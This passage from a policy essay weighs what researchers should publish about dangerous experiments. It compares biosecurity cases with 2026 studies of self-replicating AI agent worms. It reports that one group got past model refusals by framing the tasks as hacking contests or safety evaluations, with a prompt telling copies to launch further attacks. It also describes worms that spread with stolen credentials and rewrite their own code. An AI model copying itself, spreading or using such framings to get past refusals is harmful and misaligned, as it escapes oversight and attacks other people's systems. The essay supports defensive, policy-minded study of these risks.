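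*PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018. The journal's dual-use committee had agreed unanimously that the benefits, including possible improvements to vaccines, outweighed the risks. The committee reasoned that Evans's team had used known methods and had not provided new information specifically for making smallpox.

Critics replied that doctors already had smallpox vaccines and that the paper showed how to overcome practical problems in assembling a pox virus. Scientists had built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, but its genome has about 7,500 letters, while the horsepox genome has about 212,000. The committee's reasoning is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a paper that shows which known methods work together on a much larger virus can save a reader months of failed attempts.

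*PLOS ONE* did consider how someone might misuse the work, as journals are expected to do under this system. But an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal, so the most permissive journal effectively decides whether it is published.

### Review before there are results

Reviewers in both cases saw a finished experiment. The viruses already existed, and people outside the laboratories knew that the methods worked. An editor could make the details harder to obtain but could not reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. Refusing publication at this stage also denies researchers credit for years of work, whereas they may lose very little by changing a plan before they start.

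AI researchers often don't face even this late check. Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic all put their replication studies online without waiting for a journal. Many biologists also post preprints before journal review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much potentially dangerous material this puts on bioRxiv, a large preprint server for biology.

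The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, and found 2,361 matches. A language model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more harmful. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the other matches were similar, the method would flag about 550 papers in all, or 1% of the preprints searched.

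That figure depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 papers an average score of 1.16, while an open-weight model gave them 0.19 and would presumably have flagged far fewer. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers three times, its scores were not consistent enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Abstracts also rarely contain the laboratory details needed to misuse the work. The method might still help a preprint server choose which papers a person should read first. Sharma and colleagues want servers to combine open summaries with controlled access to the riskiest methods.

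In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, propose starting much earlier. Their procedure covers information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. They focus on information that people could misuse, with little or no modification, to do widespread damage.

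The lead researcher completes a short form with the project proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. The researcher completes both again at the end, in case the results are unexpected. Assessors score likelihood and impact on five-point scales, and a grid converts the scores into one of four risk categories. Most projects should pass without restrictions. Researchers on a high-risk project may have to withhold methods or data, and managers can stop the most dangerous projects.

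The first form should take under half an hour, and the second about an hour. Repeating them is sensible, but they rely on the researcher to recognise the hazard. If the researcher wrongly answers "no" to the first question, the rest of the first form is optional, and a manager has to notice the mistake. Outside advice would help. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that NSABB was meant to help with difficult dual-use experiments, but that officials rarely asked it to and that it has not done so since the H5N1 dispute.

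The committee that approves the containment plan for a replication experiment should approve a publication plan at the same time. It could then ask the researchers not to build a feature at all, so that nobody can leak or steal it. The Toronto team chose not to give its worm any means of hiding.

### What the 2026 studies released

| Group | Released | Withheld | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | Paper, prompts, set-up scripts and records of the runs | Nothing it has announced | None in the main text |
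| Toronto | Paper with an outline of the worm's design; test environment to follow | Code, most details of the tools, parts of the design and experimental data | To let others assess the threat without helping them build malware |
| Anthropic | Models, devices, main conditions and success rates | Unclear | Unclear |

Air and colleagues don't explain why Palisade released so much, but details in their paper could support a defence. Every model that completed the task is public. The harnesses that ran the Qwen agents were ordinary open-source coding tools, which the researchers had not adapted for replication, so keeping them secret would have achieved nothing.

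Publishing the prompts is harder to defend. The researchers tried to get round refusals by describing the task as, for example, a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. They published 22 versions, and the run records show which ones worked. One version also tells the agent to have its copy start the next attack, so that the chain continues without help. The extra risk is small, because a capable hacker would soon find similar wording. But a summary would have been enough for most readers, and the exact wording could have been available on request. Palisade can't easily withdraw the prompts now, since The Decoder has reproduced one in full.

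Guan and colleagues published an outline of the Toronto worm and described five of the steps in its reasoning. They left out the other steps, along with most details of the replication tools and solutions to several problems that had held the agent back. The main text does not name the model. Before removing a detail, the team considered how much harder it would be for other researchers to understand the threat without it. The team also invited governments outside Canada to contact them about the implications.

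In October, Zhou and Freeman published enough about Anthropic's experiments for outsiders to criticise them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. It is unclear whether Anthropic released the worm's code or the records of its runs. A company that warns such worms could appear within months should explain what it has released and why.

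### Weighing the help to each reader

Experts told Live Science that the main danger is criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. If they are right, researchers gain little by hiding the techniques and should concentrate on restricting access to the software that automates them.

A working self-replication harness is easier to misuse than a biology paper, because anyone who downloads it can run it. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical journals. The group set up a crude laboratory and began growing bacteria, but making a weapon took skills that the journals didn't teach, and the group never managed a large-scale release.

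Written instructions can also help an attacker's agent directly. For two of the newly disclosed flaws that the Toronto worm exploited, a single public document was enough to guide it. Researchers should therefore consider what an agent, as well as a person, could do with their paper.

A company can watch for signs of self-replication without seeing any code. Palisade's paper lists several, such as very large file transfers and unexpected use of graphics processors. The Toronto worm installed its own login keys and reused stolen passwords on one machine after another. But Guan and colleagues warn that a stealthier worm could avoid leaving such traces, so developers of more general defences will need a working worm to test them on.

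Other scientists need enough detail to check the results. Kurtzer could criticise Anthropic's experiment only because Zhou and Freeman had described its conditions. The Toronto paper also qualifies its main result by explaining that the worm did not have to set up its language model on the machines it captured in the seven-day runs. The researchers tested that step separately, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Someone who knew only the headline figure could easily assume that the worm had installed its own model during the seven-day runs.

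Withholding a detail is useful only until someone else works it out, which may not take long given how fast the Claude models improved in Palisade's tests. Attackers will probably also need the Toronto harness less as small models gain the knowledge it supplies. Researchers who withhold something should set a date, perhaps a year later, to check whether withholding it still protects anyone.

Partial redaction also fails if readers can fill in the gaps. A good programmer can work out what to build from an outline, and AI coding agents can write much of the code. Researchers could test this before release by giving the redacted paper to a coding agent on an isolated network and seeing how much of the harness it can reconstruct. If the agent rebuilds the harness within a few days, the redactions do little to prevent misuse and mostly inconvenience honest readers. The test would need its own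 review because it might produce a working worm.

Researchers can also use security as an excuse to hide weak evidence. Someone outside the team should read the full version and confirm publicly that the redactions don't change the conclusions. METR did part of this when it disclosed where Anthropic's redactions mattered to its own findings.

### Success rates, test environments, harnesses and transcripts

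These arguments lead to different answers for different parts of a study, so a single decision on the whole paper would be too crude.

A success rate should almost always be public. Publishing it warns defenders and gives an attacker little beyond an idea of which model to choose, which a few trial runs would also reveal. Researchers should report the number of runs, the refusals and any help the agent received alongside it. They can usually publish the reasons for failure too. Guan and colleagues report that 66% of the worm's failed break-ins came from errors in the attack code it wrote. An attacker could learn from that what to improve, but would also find it out on the first day of running a similar agent.

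A test environment consists of the target machines, their planted flaws and the network around them. Releasing it lets other groups compare agents under the same conditions and lets defenders practise. The environment contains no attacking agent, although an attacker could use it to improve one. The Toronto team's plan to release its environment and containment practices is therefore sensible, especially if the isolation is on by default. The researchers should keep some target machines private, because future models may learn the solutions to the public ones during training and then seem more capable than they are.

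A harness needs the most care, and whether to release it should depend on what it adds. Palisade had little reason to withhold coding tools that anyone could already download. The Toronto team was right to keep its far more powerful harness private. It could still show how much the harness contributed by having independent researchers run the worm with parts of the harness removed and publish the success rates.

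Transcripts record what an agent read, wrote and did. They are often the best evidence of whether it worked alone, and they let others check how the researchers counted refusals and successes. However, the agent may have tampered with them. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked each captured machine independently rather than relying on the worm's logs alone. Anyone who releases transcripts should also release the results of such checks.

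Other agents can also learn from successful transcripts. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's study left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A large public collection of transcripts could help agents in the same way, or be used to train a hacking model. Palisade's transcripts mostly concern simple flaws in made-up websites, so the risk from releasing them was low. For a worm that attacks widely used software, researchers should publish a few edited examples and let reviewers examine the rest.

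### Making vetted access work

Guan and colleagues want to give selected researchers access to their code, which NSABB could not arrange for the flu data in 2012. This is easier in some ways, because one university controls the code and probably fewer people need it than needed the flu data. The university had not yet settled the terms of access when they released the paper.

An applicant should have a specific defensive project, a suitable isolated network and an institution that will take responsibility for any misuse. Applicants shouldn't need a famous employer, since small security companies and researchers in poorer countries also have networks to protect. The university should publish how many applications it accepts and refuses, and allow appeals. Export controls may still prevent it from sending the code to some foreign researchers, as they threatened to do with the H5N1 results.

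Each extra copy also creates another chance of a leak. If *n* recipients each have an independent chance *p* of leaking the code in a year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. Vetting can lower each recipient's chance, but sharing would still become risky if enough researchers joined the scheme.

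The university could avoid most of this risk by keeping the worm on its own machines. An outside researcher would send a detection program, and the university's staff would run the worm against it and return the results. Researchers who needed to inspect the code could read it there without taking a copy. This would be slower than downloading the worm, and the university would have to pay for staff and graphics processors. A funder that requires researchers to withhold a harness should therefore pay for such a service from the start. In the H5N1 case, officials tried to design a sharing system while two finished papers were waiting to be published, and they ran out of time.
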